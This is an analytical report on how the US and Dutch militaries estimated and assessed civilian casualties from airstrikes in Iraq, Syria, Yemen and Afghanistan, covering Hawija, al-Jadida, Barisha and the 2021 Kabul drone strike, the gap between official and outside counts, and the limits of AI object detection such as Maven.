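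To judge the planners, a reviewer would need to know how much explosive they thought was there, where that figure came from and whether anyone asked what would happen if it all exploded. The Dutch were poorly placed to ask these questions. In January 2025 a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former minister, concluded that their intelligence position in Iraq had been structurally inadequate. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* notes that the commission found systematic errors, with lessons about intelligence for the whole coalition as well as the Netherlands. An ally that receives an estimate without the intelligence behind it can hardly check its accuracy, only whether the estimated harm is acceptable.

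According to PAX's *Ten years after Hawija*, Sorgdrager also found that the government had failed to inform parliament promptly, adequately or carefully about the suspected deaths. In its account of the findings, PAX adds that senior officials withheld important information. DutchNews reports that Jeanine Hennis, who was defence minister at the time of the strike, also misled MPs by telling them that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. The commission found that the pilot had no say. The error was significant because it led parliament to believe there was a final human check when there was none.

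The government has apologised but still maintains that the strike was lawful. Bijleveld said the Netherlands was "responsible but not liable" because the factory was a legitimate target. She contrasted Hawija with a Dutch strike in Mosul that had hit a private home by mistake. Parliament nevertheless voted for a €4 million scheme for the Hawija region. The government's legal position is arguable, but it depends on whether the planners had good reason to expect far fewer deaths than occurred, and the factory's legitimacy as a target does not establish that.

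### The video that had supposedly been overwritten

A Dutch F-16 flew over Hawija on the morning after the strike and filmed the damage. When the Sorgdrager commission asked for the footage, the defence ministry said someone had recorded over it. In late March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, the ministry found the video.

The ministry explained what had gone wrong in a letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). A second commission, under Harm Brouwer, had established that the original footage was in archives at Leeuwarden and Volkel throughout Sorgdrager's inquiry, filed according to the practice of the time. Parts of it were also in a compilation that the Dutch detachment had made for the American battle damage assessment. The ministry had given Sorgdrager this compilation, but nobody had recognised the clips. Brouwer found no sign that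 anyone had deliberately hidden the video and attributed the failure to misunderstandings, staff changes, confused terminology and the passage of time.

Brouwer thought the footage had been of limited military use because an American drone soon took much sharper pictures from closer range. But the detachment had the Dutch video several days before the American pictures, so the video was important evidence of what the Dutch knew and when. Sorgdrager reopened her inquiry and delivered an addendum in January 2026. She noted that the minister and senior officials had watched the compilation on 9 June 2015. In her view, it must have been clear to them that civilians had almost certainly died.

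Three outside investigators reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the same flight. They were examining the detachment commander, whom Sorgdrager had criticised for leaving suspected civilian casualties out of his After Action Report, and they cleared him. They agreed that the footage showed a very large secondary explosion, but they saw no facts or activity in it that pointed to civilian casualties, and they noted that normal life had resumed.

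The two findings can be reconciled because they answer different questions. Sorgdrager asked what a sensible person would infer from a devastated neighbourhood, while the investigators asked what the commander should have put on the form. By established practice, the detachment reported only what it or a coalition partner had observed. The commander had telephoned the ministry within hours of the strike to warn that civilians might have died, so at least one person in The Hague knew of his warning, although the form did not mention possible civilian deaths.

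That practice affects far more than one strike. The investigators checked more than 500 forms from October 2014 to the end of 2016 and found only one that mentioned suspected civilian casualties. This mostly reflects the fact that pilots cannot see inside buildings, but a historian who had only those forms might conclude that the Dutch campaign had caused almost no civilian harm.

### The house in al-Jadida

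On 17 March 2017, during the battle for west Mosul, American aircraft dropped a single 500-pound guided bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district. Iraqi troops had asked for help against two Islamic State snipers on the upper floor. The house collapsed on the families sheltering below.

In May that year, a US military inquiry under Brigadier General Matthew Isler reported that the collapse had killed 101 civilians in the house and four in a neighbouring building. It could not account for another 36 people who had allegedly been there. The inquiry concluded that the officers who approved the strike neither knew nor could have predicted that the civilians were there. Cloud had kept surveillance aircraft from watching the area for the two days before the strike.

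Isler said the house collapsed because Islamic State had put a large quantity of explosives in it. His engineers calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than about a fifth of the building, mostly at the front of the upper floor, and that the destruction they found would have required more than 1,000 pounds of explosive. Investigators also detected residues that were common in Islamic State's explosives and did not match the filling of the American bomb.

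Residents disputed this, telling reporters that the fighters had not stored explosives in the house, and rescuers who had dug for the bodies said they had found no sign of any. These witnesses had been much closer to the house than Isler's engineers and had been there before the site was disturbed, whereas an investigator arriving later has to work out which rubble came from the explosion and which from the digging.

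Neither side's evidence is decisive. Neighbours hiding from a battle could easily have missed fighters carrying explosives into a house, and rescuers looking for survivors were not collecting chemical samples. Residues of Islamic State explosives are also unsurprising on a street where the group had been fighting. The engineering calculation is the stronger part of the American case, but it depends on how well the engineers understood the construction of a house that no longer existed. The US military's public summary did not give outsiders enough detail to repeat the work. The explosives may well have been there, since a single bomb of that size would not normally flatten such a building, but the residents' denial is a good reason to publish the samples and calculations.

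The dispute affects who is to blame. If there were explosives, Islamic State bears much of the responsibility for the scale of the deaths, and the planners may have forecast the bomb's own effects correctly. If there were none, the planners badly underestimated what their weapon would do to the house. Either way, they misjudged how many people were inside. The Iraqi authorities had urged residents of Mosul to stay in their homes, so an intact house near the front line was likely to have a family inside. It is harder to say that the planners should have expected a hundred people, but "could not have predicted" is too generous if it means they could reasonably have expected the house to be empty.

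### Using an estimate after the strike

A preserved estimate is good evidence of what the staff expected and of the conditions on which they approved the attack. It can undermine a commander's claim to have been surprised by eight casualties if the worksheet predicted eight. An estimate of zero gives some support to a commander accused of deliberately killing civilians, unless there is evidence that the staff knew the figure was wrong.

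The estimate cannot show that the expectation was sound. To judge that, the reviewer has to check the date of the images, the source of the population figures and any intelligence about the contents of the building. At Hawija, even the government whose aircraft dropped the bombs had little means of checking these independently. Checking may be harder still when software fills in the worksheet, because the reviewer also needs to know which data the program used and whether anyone could have corrected them.

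An estimate also cannot show who died. It would be circular for a military to doubt a report of civilian deaths because its own planners had expected none, yet this is a temptation for staff who judge whether such reports are credible.

A fairer test of the method is to compare forecasts with results over many strikes, because a single bad result does not prove that the method is bad. Defense Daily reported a proposal to recalibrate the method if it systematically underestimated civilian casualties. The Pentagon replied that the process was rigorous and routinely updated with analysis of weapons and strikes. But the comparison needs a reliable count of the dead from each strike. If the military misses most of the deaths, its forecasts will look much more accurate than they are.

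## The US system for assessing civilian casualty reports, 2014 to 2026

Before the US military can compare its forecasts with what happened, it has to find out how many civilians its strikes killed. Until about 2014 it mostly used formal investigations. During the air campaign against Islamic State, reports came in too fast for that, so the American-led coalition devised a shorter procedure, the civilian casualty assessment, which could start without a commander's order. The military has relied mainly on these assessments since then.

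*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system worked. Congress had required the study, which the research organisation RAND carried out with another institute, CNA. The researchers interviewed more than 80 officials, military planners and staff of non-governmental organisations, and analysed a random sample of the more than 3,000 assessments, investigation files and other records they collected. One reviewer was Matthew Isler, the general who had led the inquiry into the al-Jadida strike and had since retired.

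### One report, from a Facebook post to a decision

The US military has to learn of a report of civilian casualties before it can assess it. Some reports come from its own pilots and analysts, and others from journalists, human rights groups or social media. Survivors often don't know whom to tell. Rahat Gul, an Afghan who lost his son in a US strike on a gathering of pine nut farmers, said his family "wouldn't even know where and how to file an official complaint", according to Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*. In a coalition campaign, survivors may not know which country dropped the bomb.

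If the post reaches the military, staff note the date, time and place and look for a matching strike. They can close the report if they find no American or coalition action nearby. This check is sensible in a war where several air forces are bombing the same towns, but it depends on the records. Staff typed the entries in some strike logs by hand, based on what a unit told them. One American operator told McNerney and colleagues that data were missing, but could not say how much. A wrong digit in the log, or a neighbour who gives the wrong day, could end the inquiry.

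A report may also drop out of the record if a partner was responsible. When the coalition found no strike of its own but thought Iraqi forces might have carried out the attack, it sent the details to the Iraqis. It did not ask what they concluded or keep its own count of the deaths they caused.

If the staff find a matching strike, a small team called a civilian casualty cell gathers evidence such as drone video, chat messages and targeting data. In the campaign against Islamic State, the cell was supposed to ask whoever had authorised the strike for this evidence, although the air unit often had better records. Some members of the cell could not access the classified network that held the official damage assessments. After the military replaced the system that stored its strike video, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database.

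Urgent strikes in defence of troops were especially hard to reconstruct because they often lacked the intelligence package and damage estimate prepared for planned attacks. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, the coalition needed ten people working on nothing else to reconstruct three days of bombing before it could tell whether one of its bombs had hit the building in question.

### The "more likely than not" test

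An official then decides whether the report is credible, meaning that US or coalition action more likely than not killed or injured civilians. Defense officials told RAND that they interpreted this as a probability of 51 per cent. A report can therefore be found "not credible" because the staff have too little evidence either way, even if the military hasn't shown it to be false.

RAND found that the military often applied a stricter test to strikes on buildings. Staff tended to reject a report if the military's own video showed no dead or injured civilians, in effect requiring positive proof from military sources. But drone video of a collapsed roof cannot show who is underneath. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. The sample is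 small and from a different war, but it suggests that video showing no bodies is weak evidence that a strike on a house harmed no civilians.

The neighbour's report can show how little. Suppose the staff think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is true, because the post names the victims and the log confirms a strike on that house. Suppose also that the video would miss the bodies nine times out of ten, and would never show bodies that were not there. If the staff watch the video and see none, the chance that the report is true becomes:

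(0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 1.00) = 0.57

The report is still credible at 57 per cent. If the strike had hit a car on an open road, where the video might miss casualties only one time in ten, the same calculation would give 13 per cent and the staff would be right to reject the report. The staff need to know both what the video shows and how often video misses casualties at that kind of target.

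In March 2017, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa, Syria, after concluding that 30 Islamic State fighters were using it. Reports of civilian deaths soon followed. The military knew it had hit the school but found no photographs or video confirming the deaths, so it judged the reports not credible. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and few had survived. When Human Rights Watch passed on its evidence, the military reversed its decision.

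The military deserves some credit for reopening the case, but few families have an international organisation to gather evidence for them. RAND also found reversals that involved no outside evidence. In these cases, staff had rejected a report about a building they knew the military had hit, and more military imagery later showed the casualties.

### What 1,311 assessments contained

In a December 2021 investigation, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Azmat Khan of the New York Times compared the military's assessments with what she found at strike sites. The newspaper had used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Fewer than 20 had been public before. The collection ran to more than 5,400 pages, according to The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty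 Files*.

The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 cases credible, or about one in six. It recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of those. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing, and only one mentioned a possible breach of the rules of engagement. Military officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in just two cases. The command that had approved a strike often also examined it.

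The newspaper visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the accepted sites, reporters located the exact point of impact and found survivors. They checked deaths against death certificates, identity documents and hospital records. The basic details often matched the military's files, but Khan found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted.

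One of the largest discrepancies was at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria that American special forces bombed in July 2016. They reported killing 85 fighters, but Khan found that they had hit houses where farming families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. When a force records the dead as fighters, nobody reading its strike report has a reason to open a civilian casualty file.

The files also record mistakes that the military discovered itself. In Ramadi, Iraq, US forces attacked a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A military review later established that the object was a child. The reviewers could correct the original observers' mistake only because the child was visible on camera.

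Khan's work is strong evidence that the military missed many deaths, but it does not give an error rate for all the rejected reports. The visits were not a random sample, and reporters could investigate most thoroughly where survivors were still nearby. An earlier investigation by Khan and Anand Gopal comes closer to a rate. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) reports that they examined nearly 150 coalition strikes in Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. That rate may not hold for the whole campaign either, because conditions varied so much from place to place.

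Nobody can calculate such a rate from the military's own files, because the military opens a file only after somebody has reported or noticed possible harm. This is a form of selective verification, in which people check only some decisions and the way those decisions are chosen biases the measured error rate. Strikes that nobody reports go into the record as successes, including any that killed a whole family and left no one to report the deaths.

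### How often investigators went to look

The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute studied the military's more formal investigations. Their report, *In Search of Answers*, covers 228 investigations of reported civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. The researchers also interviewed current and former officers, government officials and human rights experts.

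The research team found that investigators had visited the scene in 16 per cent of cases (about 36) and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent (about 49). Writing in Just Security, the team acknowledged that some investigators had gathered evidence in other ways, such as meeting witnesses elsewhere or asking local people for photographs. But investigators who had not done so rarely explained why, and their superiors accepted their conclusions anyway.

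These percentages are low for inquiries that were supposed to be the military's more thorough kind, in a period when it often had troops on the ground. The later assessments of strikes on Islamic State involved even less contact with witnesses, partly because the United States had few ground forces in Iraq and Syria to protect a visiting team. The shortage of troops does not explain why officials made so little use of witnesses they could have reached by telephone.

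Hina Shamsi, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented the family hit by the 2021 Kabul drone strike, saw a more basic problem. In *Answers to Questions for the Record of The Senate Judiciary Committee*, Shamsi (2022) wrote that a department that consults only its own sources is "essentially using the same information it used to carry out strikes". If an analyst missed the family in the video before the attack, a reviewer watching the same video may well miss them too. She wanted people outside the chain of command that ordered a strike to assess the harm it caused.

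The military also made little use of what its investigations found. People involved in a strike told RAND they usually did not see the results. After US forces mistakenly bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, investigators studied that attack in detail but did not compare it with earlier ones, so they did not recognise that many of its causes had occurred before. Between 2009 and 2012, the military had repeatedly analysed groups of incidents in Afghanistan and changed its tactics. McNerney and colleagues credit this work with reducing the number and rate of civilian casualties.

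Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, told the New York Times that the military tried to learn from its mistakes and investigated every credible case. He added that an honest mistake, made with the best information available, was not in itself grounds for discipline. That is a fair statement of the law, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the military had no good way to tell honest mistakes from careless ones.

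### Two counts of the same war

| Place and period | US or coalition count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Islamic State, first two years | 152 killed | At least 1,500 casualties |
| Battle of Raqqa, 2017 | 178 killed, 62 wounded | 774 to 1,600 casualties |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 killed | 490 to 1,118 killed |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 killed | 559 killed |

The first pair of figures comes from Just Security and the others from RAND. The UN mission in Afghanistan produced the outside count for that country. The British monitoring group Airwars produced the other outside counts, working with Amnesty International and local organisations on the one for Raqqa. "Casualties" can include the wounded, so the first two comparisons are rough, but the gaps are too large for differences in wording to explain.

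A 2018 Joint Staff review examined 191 incidents that the coalition had accepted as credible and found that military sources had identified all but 23. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Defense Department identified from 2015 to 2017. RAND explains that the military was good at noticing one or two people on a road or in a car, but bad at noticing a family inside a building. Khan's files fit this explanation. In more than half of the accepted cases, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was already on its way, which a drone can film.

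The military therefore missed the kind of strike that tends to kill the most people. It could have been good at recognising incidents and still missed most of the deaths.

### How Airwars grades an incident

Airwars collects reports from local news and social media, usually without visiting the scene. Its researchers group the reports that seem to describe the same event, record a minimum and maximum number of deaths, and give the incident a grade.

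| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A force has accepted responsibility |
| Fair | At least two credible sources report the harm, and a force was known or likely to be operating nearby |
| Weak | The claim has a single source |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces |
| Discounted | The dead were probably fighters, or another party was probably responsible |

Airwars uses "contested" more narrowly than lawyers or reviewers might. An incident is contested if some residents blame a coalition aircraft and others blame Russia, even when everyone agrees that eight civilians died. But if two good local sources blame the coalition and the coalition denies it, Airwars may grade the incident "fair", although the parties disagree about the facts. RAND's range for Syria in 2019 included only confirmed and fair incidents, so it excludes deaths in contested incidents even though some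 force killed those people.

A "confirmed" grade also depends on the attacker's admission, so it helps track what governments have accepted but is not independent evidence that their counts are right.

Remote counts of deaths can be unreliable. An armed group that controls a town can pressure residents and journalists, and it benefits if people describe its dead fighters as civilians. Ten websites may repeat one claim and look like ten sources. Witnesses can usually tell that an aircraft bombed them, but often not whose aircraft it was. These problems could make a count too high or assign deaths to the wrong force. Internet blackouts and a shortage of local reporters would make it too low. Names, photographs and hospital records reduce the uncertainty, but the evidence varies greatly between incidents.

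The military replies that it has information outsiders lack. It knows where its aircraft were, which weapons they released and what intelligence led to the attack, and it may have hours of video. This is a strong argument when the dispute is over whether the coalition carried out a strike at all. An outside researcher can interview many witnesses to the damage and still mistake an Iraqi mortar attack for an American airstrike.

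When the military accepts that it hit a building and the only question is who was inside, neighbours, relatives and hospital staff usually know more than a drone operator does. For Raqqa, the outside investigators also spent three months doing fieldwork, so the objections to remote counting apply less to their results. Combining military and outside evidence would have been better than choosing between them, and RAND recommended that the military use more outside information and publish a range of estimates. The coalition sometimes worked with Airwars in this way, but how well they cooperated often depended on the individuals involved.

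### Three people and seventy reports a month

The military had assigned very few people to these assessments. In October 2020, the cell covering Iraq and Syria consisted of an artillery officer, an infantryman and an intelligence analyst, all of whom had other duties. The team in Afghanistan had five members, and that summer a Marine captain had been running it in a post meant for a lieutenant colonel, two ranks higher. Members of both teams had no formal training in assessing civilian harm. Central Command, which oversaw both wars, had no dedicated cell at its headquarters.

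The 2,866 assessments known to the New York Times work out at about 70 a month. Three people working full time would have had less than one working day for each, including the time needed to find the records, watch the video and contact anyone outside the military. (The size of the cell may have been different when most of those reports arrived.)

US Africa Command staffed its cell for assessing civilian casualty reports with people who had other jobs, and one official there called the work an "assignment that no one wants to handle". Another said the cell would be "underwater" if the number of incidents rose. At European Command, which had no cell, officials planning for a possible war with a major power doubted that anyone could investigate every report. One worried that an enemy would use bots to flood an online reporting form with false claims.

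Those concerns are reasonable, but McNerney and colleagues point out that the existing counts are only estimates too. The military could still estimate civilian harm in a much larger war, even if it used different methods and could not examine each incident.

### The 2022 plan and the cuts that followed

In January 2022, a month after Khan's articles and five months after the Kabul strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to improve how the military prevented and responded to civilian harm. *Towards Accountability* (2024), a law review article, calls the Cabinet-level commitment behind the plan unprecedented. The plan was released in August 2022 and contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025.

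The Pentagon set up a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then required by law. The center trained and advised commands and was supposed to collect lessons from past incidents. In December 2023 the department issued Instruction 3000.17, its first civilian harm policy for all the commands. By February 2025, five of the ten combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, had drafted their own policies to go with it.

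The Army was also building a shared database, due to open in October 2025, with a standard form for reporting incidents and a place to store the evidence. RAND had found that records were scattered or missing, and the database would have helped with this. It would also have made it easier to look for patterns across many strikes.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that seven of the programme's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and the other four were partly complete. (A more detailed list in the same evaluation gives six and five.) That month, the acting head of policy at the Pentagon and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed closing the center or cutting it heavily. The Army also wanted to abolish the plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center.

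By April 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had not announced a decision, but parts of it had acted as if it had made one. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, the Army had stopped paying for the database, and the center had lost many of its staff and leaders. One command had cut most of its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025. The inspector general reclassified all 11 objectives as at risk and warned that the department might fail to comply with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have.

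The Under Secretary for Policy replied that the center still had full-time staff and that the department was obeying the law. He wanted the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities and saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general was not satisfied, because the law also gives the center specific tasks and requires a senior official to oversee the policy, and employing some staff does not show that anyone is doing that work.

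Besides the cuts, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that hiring was slow and that the programme's steering committee had waited until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions. The committee tracked progress with software in which offices reported on themselves, and Pentagon staff admitted that the data were unreliable. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended measuring whether the plan was having any effect, but the department disagreed. Without such measurements, the department might not have known whether it was harming fewer civilians or counting them more accurately, even if it had completed all 133 actions.

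### The Yemen admissions

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties became public in August 2026, at first through a leak. The military accepted that it had killed 80 civilians at Ras Isa port in Yemen in April 2025, 68 in a strike on a detention centre, and five in a strike on a home in the capital, Sanaa. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) notes that the only comparable admission was for the 105 deaths at al-Jadida in 2017.

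The figures from Airwars and the military were unusually close. Airwars had counted at least 84 deaths at the port, slightly more than the military, and three or four at the home in Sanaa, slightly fewer. Airwars had also reported all three incidents to the military. The military, which had its own records, therefore agreed that events identified by remote researchers had happened on roughly the scale they described. This is good evidence against dismissing the researchers' work as a whole, although large attacks with many witnesses are the easiest to document from a distance.

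The agreement did not extend to the rest of the campaign, in which US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes over seven weeks. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The military accepted 153 deaths in three incidents, about two-thirds of the deaths that Airwars counted but only a tenth of the incidents. In most of the incidents, families who believed that an American strike had killed a relative still had no admission.

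The admissions came 16 months after the port attack, and they do not show that the assessment system had recovered from the cuts. A few officials can confirm that a strike killed dozens of people at a well-known port, but they would need more time and better records to examine a strike that killed two people in a village.

Most of the dead at Ras Isa worked at the port. Human Rights Watch had called the attack an apparent war crime in June 2025. The military's acceptance of the civilian deaths removes one possible defence, that the victims were fighters. It does not show how many workers the planners expected to be there or what military advantage they thought would justify killing them.

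## Barisha in 2019 and Kabul in 2021: one vehicle, two readings of the evidence

Drone video shows people in a car much better than people in a house, which should make strikes on vehicles easier for the military to assess, but it may not establish who those people were. American forces destroyed a van near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 and a car in Kabul in August 2021, and both times announced that they had stopped a threat. Survivors and relatives replied that the men in the vehicles were civilians going home from work. The military withdrew its account of the Kabul strike after 19 days but has never publicly withdrawn its account of Barisha.

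### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the founder of Islamic State, was hiding, and he blew himself up. A few hundred metres away, American aircraft fired on a van carrying three men. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later removed part of the arm.

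Barakat's account first appeared in *Syrians Say U.S. Helicopter Fire Killed Civilians During The Raid On Baghdadi* (2019), a report by the American public radio network NPR. He said the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and his friends were driving him home by the shortest road, which ran through Barisha. He said they knew nothing about the raid, and that when the first shots hit the van, they ran and the aircraft fired at them again.

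General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van had come towards US forces and "displayed hostile intent". Another defence official said that, according to initial reports, someone in the van had shot at the helicopters. The military later dropped that claim. In a 2020 email, an official wrote that there had been no shooting from the van.

AI's part in the strike was not reported until 2026. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version Airwars published, credits the disclosure to *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The claim therefore rests on Manson's reporting, not on any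 record the military has released. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book for Lawfare, praises its neutrality but says Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

### What the military had in its file

After NPR's report, a military spokesman told NPR (2020) that a formal investigation had begun. In June 2020 the military rejected Barakat's claim as not credible. Central Command later said it had not ordered a formal investigation because the claim was not credible. NPR sued for the records and eventually obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, with aerial photographs.

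According to the documents that NPR obtained, the decisive events took about a minute. Early in the raid, the troops had fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, though Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning. At 11.26 pm the troops saw the van approach a junction where they had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to warn it off. At 11.27 an aircraft fired across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving.

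NPR calculated that a driver going only 15 miles an hour would have had two or three seconds to react to those shots, on an unlit road. At the same speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the previous 165 metres, so there was time for an earlier warning. In the troops' defence, the van was by then less than half a minute from their position, and if it had contained a bomb, hesitation could have killed them. Their fear may have been reasonable, but a driver's failure to stop within three seconds is very weak evidence that he has decided to ignore a warning.

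The other evidence against the men was no stronger. A pilot thought he saw secondary explosions and inferred that the van was carrying weapons, but the assessors could not establish what had exploded. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) noted that the military had found no weapons. An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with the intelligence that the men were enemy fighters, "if the existing intelligence so supports", but in March 2023 Central Command said it had no record that anyone had written one.

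The assessors questioned whether NPR's sources were truthful, partly because reports gave different casualty numbers. Those reports may have counted people who died elsewhere in the raid. The assessors apparently never contacted Barakat, who could have told them where he had been working.

Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the assessment dealt with whether the troops had acted reasonably and did not properly examine whether they had mistaken civilians for fighters. This is probably the assessment's worst flaw. A report of civilian deaths can be credible even if the troops made an honest mistake, so the military could have accepted that its troops killed two farm workers and still defended the decision to shoot.

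### What it means for the detection to be correct

An object-detection model learns from images in which people have drawn labelled boxes around vehicles, buildings and other objects. It then draws its own labelled boxes on new video. Testers usually count a detection as correct if the box sits over a real object of the right type. Engineers also call the human labels "ground truth", but these labels cover much less than the ground truth a reviewer of a strike needs. Maven was right at Barisha by the engineers' standard, because there was a vehicle on the road.

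| Judgment | Who or what made it | What the later evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| There is a vehicle on the road | Maven, reportedly | Correct |
| It is heading towards US troops | People | Correct |
| The driver is ignoring a warning | People | Doubtful, as he had two or three seconds to react |
| The van is carrying weapons | A pilot, after the first strike | Unconfirmed; the military found none |
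| The men are enemy fighters | People | Disputed; no intelligence file to support it |

An accuracy score for the software would count the first row as a success whether the passengers were fighters or labourers. Maven apparently did not make the other four judgments, so it would be unfair to blame it for them. But the detection affected the outcome, because without it the troops might have noticed the van later or not at all.

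Soldiers have good reason to want this ability. According to Kraus, an algorithm used in an early raid in Somalia detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But when software finds more vehicles, people have to make more decisions about who is inside them, and they may know no more about the passengers than they did before.

To judge Maven's role, a reviewer would need to know when the alert appeared and what the commander saw. If it appeared several minutes before 11.26, the troops could have given a warning that a driver had time to obey, but if it appeared as the van reached the junction, they had about a minute. NPR's account of the 2020 assessment does not mention Maven. Kraus writes that the Pentagon has for years kept the project exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests, so Barakat's supporters had little chance of learning that there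 was an alert.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people from Afghanistan. McKenzie, then commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that after the bombing his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence over 36 hours about further attacks by ISIS-K, Islamic State's Afghan branch (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He said a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. By his account, the military had as many as six Reaper drones watching a compound that it linked to the group on the morning of 29 August, and a white Corolla stopped there at 8.52.

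The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for Nutrition and Education International, a California aid group. The drones followed him around the city until 4.51 pm, when he backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car and killed ten people. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) identifies the dead as Ahmadi, his cousin Naser, his 20-year-old son Zamir and seven children, the youngest aged two.

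*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The pages show how the analysts interpreted an ordinary working day. The explanations in the last column come from the Times, the military and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

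| What the drones filmed | How the analysts read it | The later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at a compound, where a man handed over a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K base | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| Men loading containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's family |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Lifts for colleagues |
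| A man in the courtyard | A fellow plotter | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Probably a propane tank |

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later attributed much of this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in ways that support an existing belief. A jug of water looked like part of a bomb because it was going into a car the analysts already suspected. A similar error developed within minutes on the Vincennes, but the Kabul analysts had all day, and the extra time seems to have made them more confident.

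To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the analysts start by giving the car a 10 per cent chance of belonging to an attacker. They then see five things, such as a bag, a detour and some jugs, and treat each as twice as likely for an attacker as for anyone else. The odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and the probability rises to 78 per cent. If each was in fact just as likely for an aid worker, the probability should have stayed at 10 per cent. Five more hours of equally uninformative video, read the same way, would have made the error larger.

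One way to catch this is to ask how often innocent people do the same things. Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, as Just Security points out, and people carry containers in a city with water shortages. McKenzie acknowledged that his forces had tracked many other people that day but lacked the resources to track any of them as closely as Ahmadi. The analysts therefore had little to compare him with.

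The original intelligence may have been fairly good. Rockets hit the airport area the next day, and Times journalists identified the car that had launched them as a white Toyota. McKenzie cited that attack as proof that the first compound belonged to ISIS-K. Khan puts the launch about 200 metres from the compound and reports that the building was the home of Ahmadi's employer. If Khan is right, there was a plot involving a white Toyota nearby, but the analysts followed a different car.

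The strike team also had evidence against its interpretation. During the day Ahmadi went into the office of an American aid group, which the team did not recognise. One interviewee told investigators that by the time the car reached the courtyard, new intelligence indicated that the attack would not happen until the next day. The team still fired because it feared losing the target.

### From "righteous" to a mistake

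Within 20 minutes of the strike, several officials and members of the strike team knew that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on video. Within three hours, analysts who reviewed the footage frame by frame concluded that three children had died, and an officer told two senior commanders. Yet Central Command announced later that day that it had "no indications at this time" of civilian deaths. In a further statement it acknowledged that secondary explosions might have killed civilians, but did not mention the children. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

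The Times published its own investigation on 10 September. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's relatives and co-workers and used security-camera footage to reconstruct his movements almost minute by minute. They found no evidence of explosives in the car. Experts consulted by the Times and the Washington Post noted that the surrounding buildings were still standing and nearby trees had kept some of their leaves, which did not fit a large second blast.

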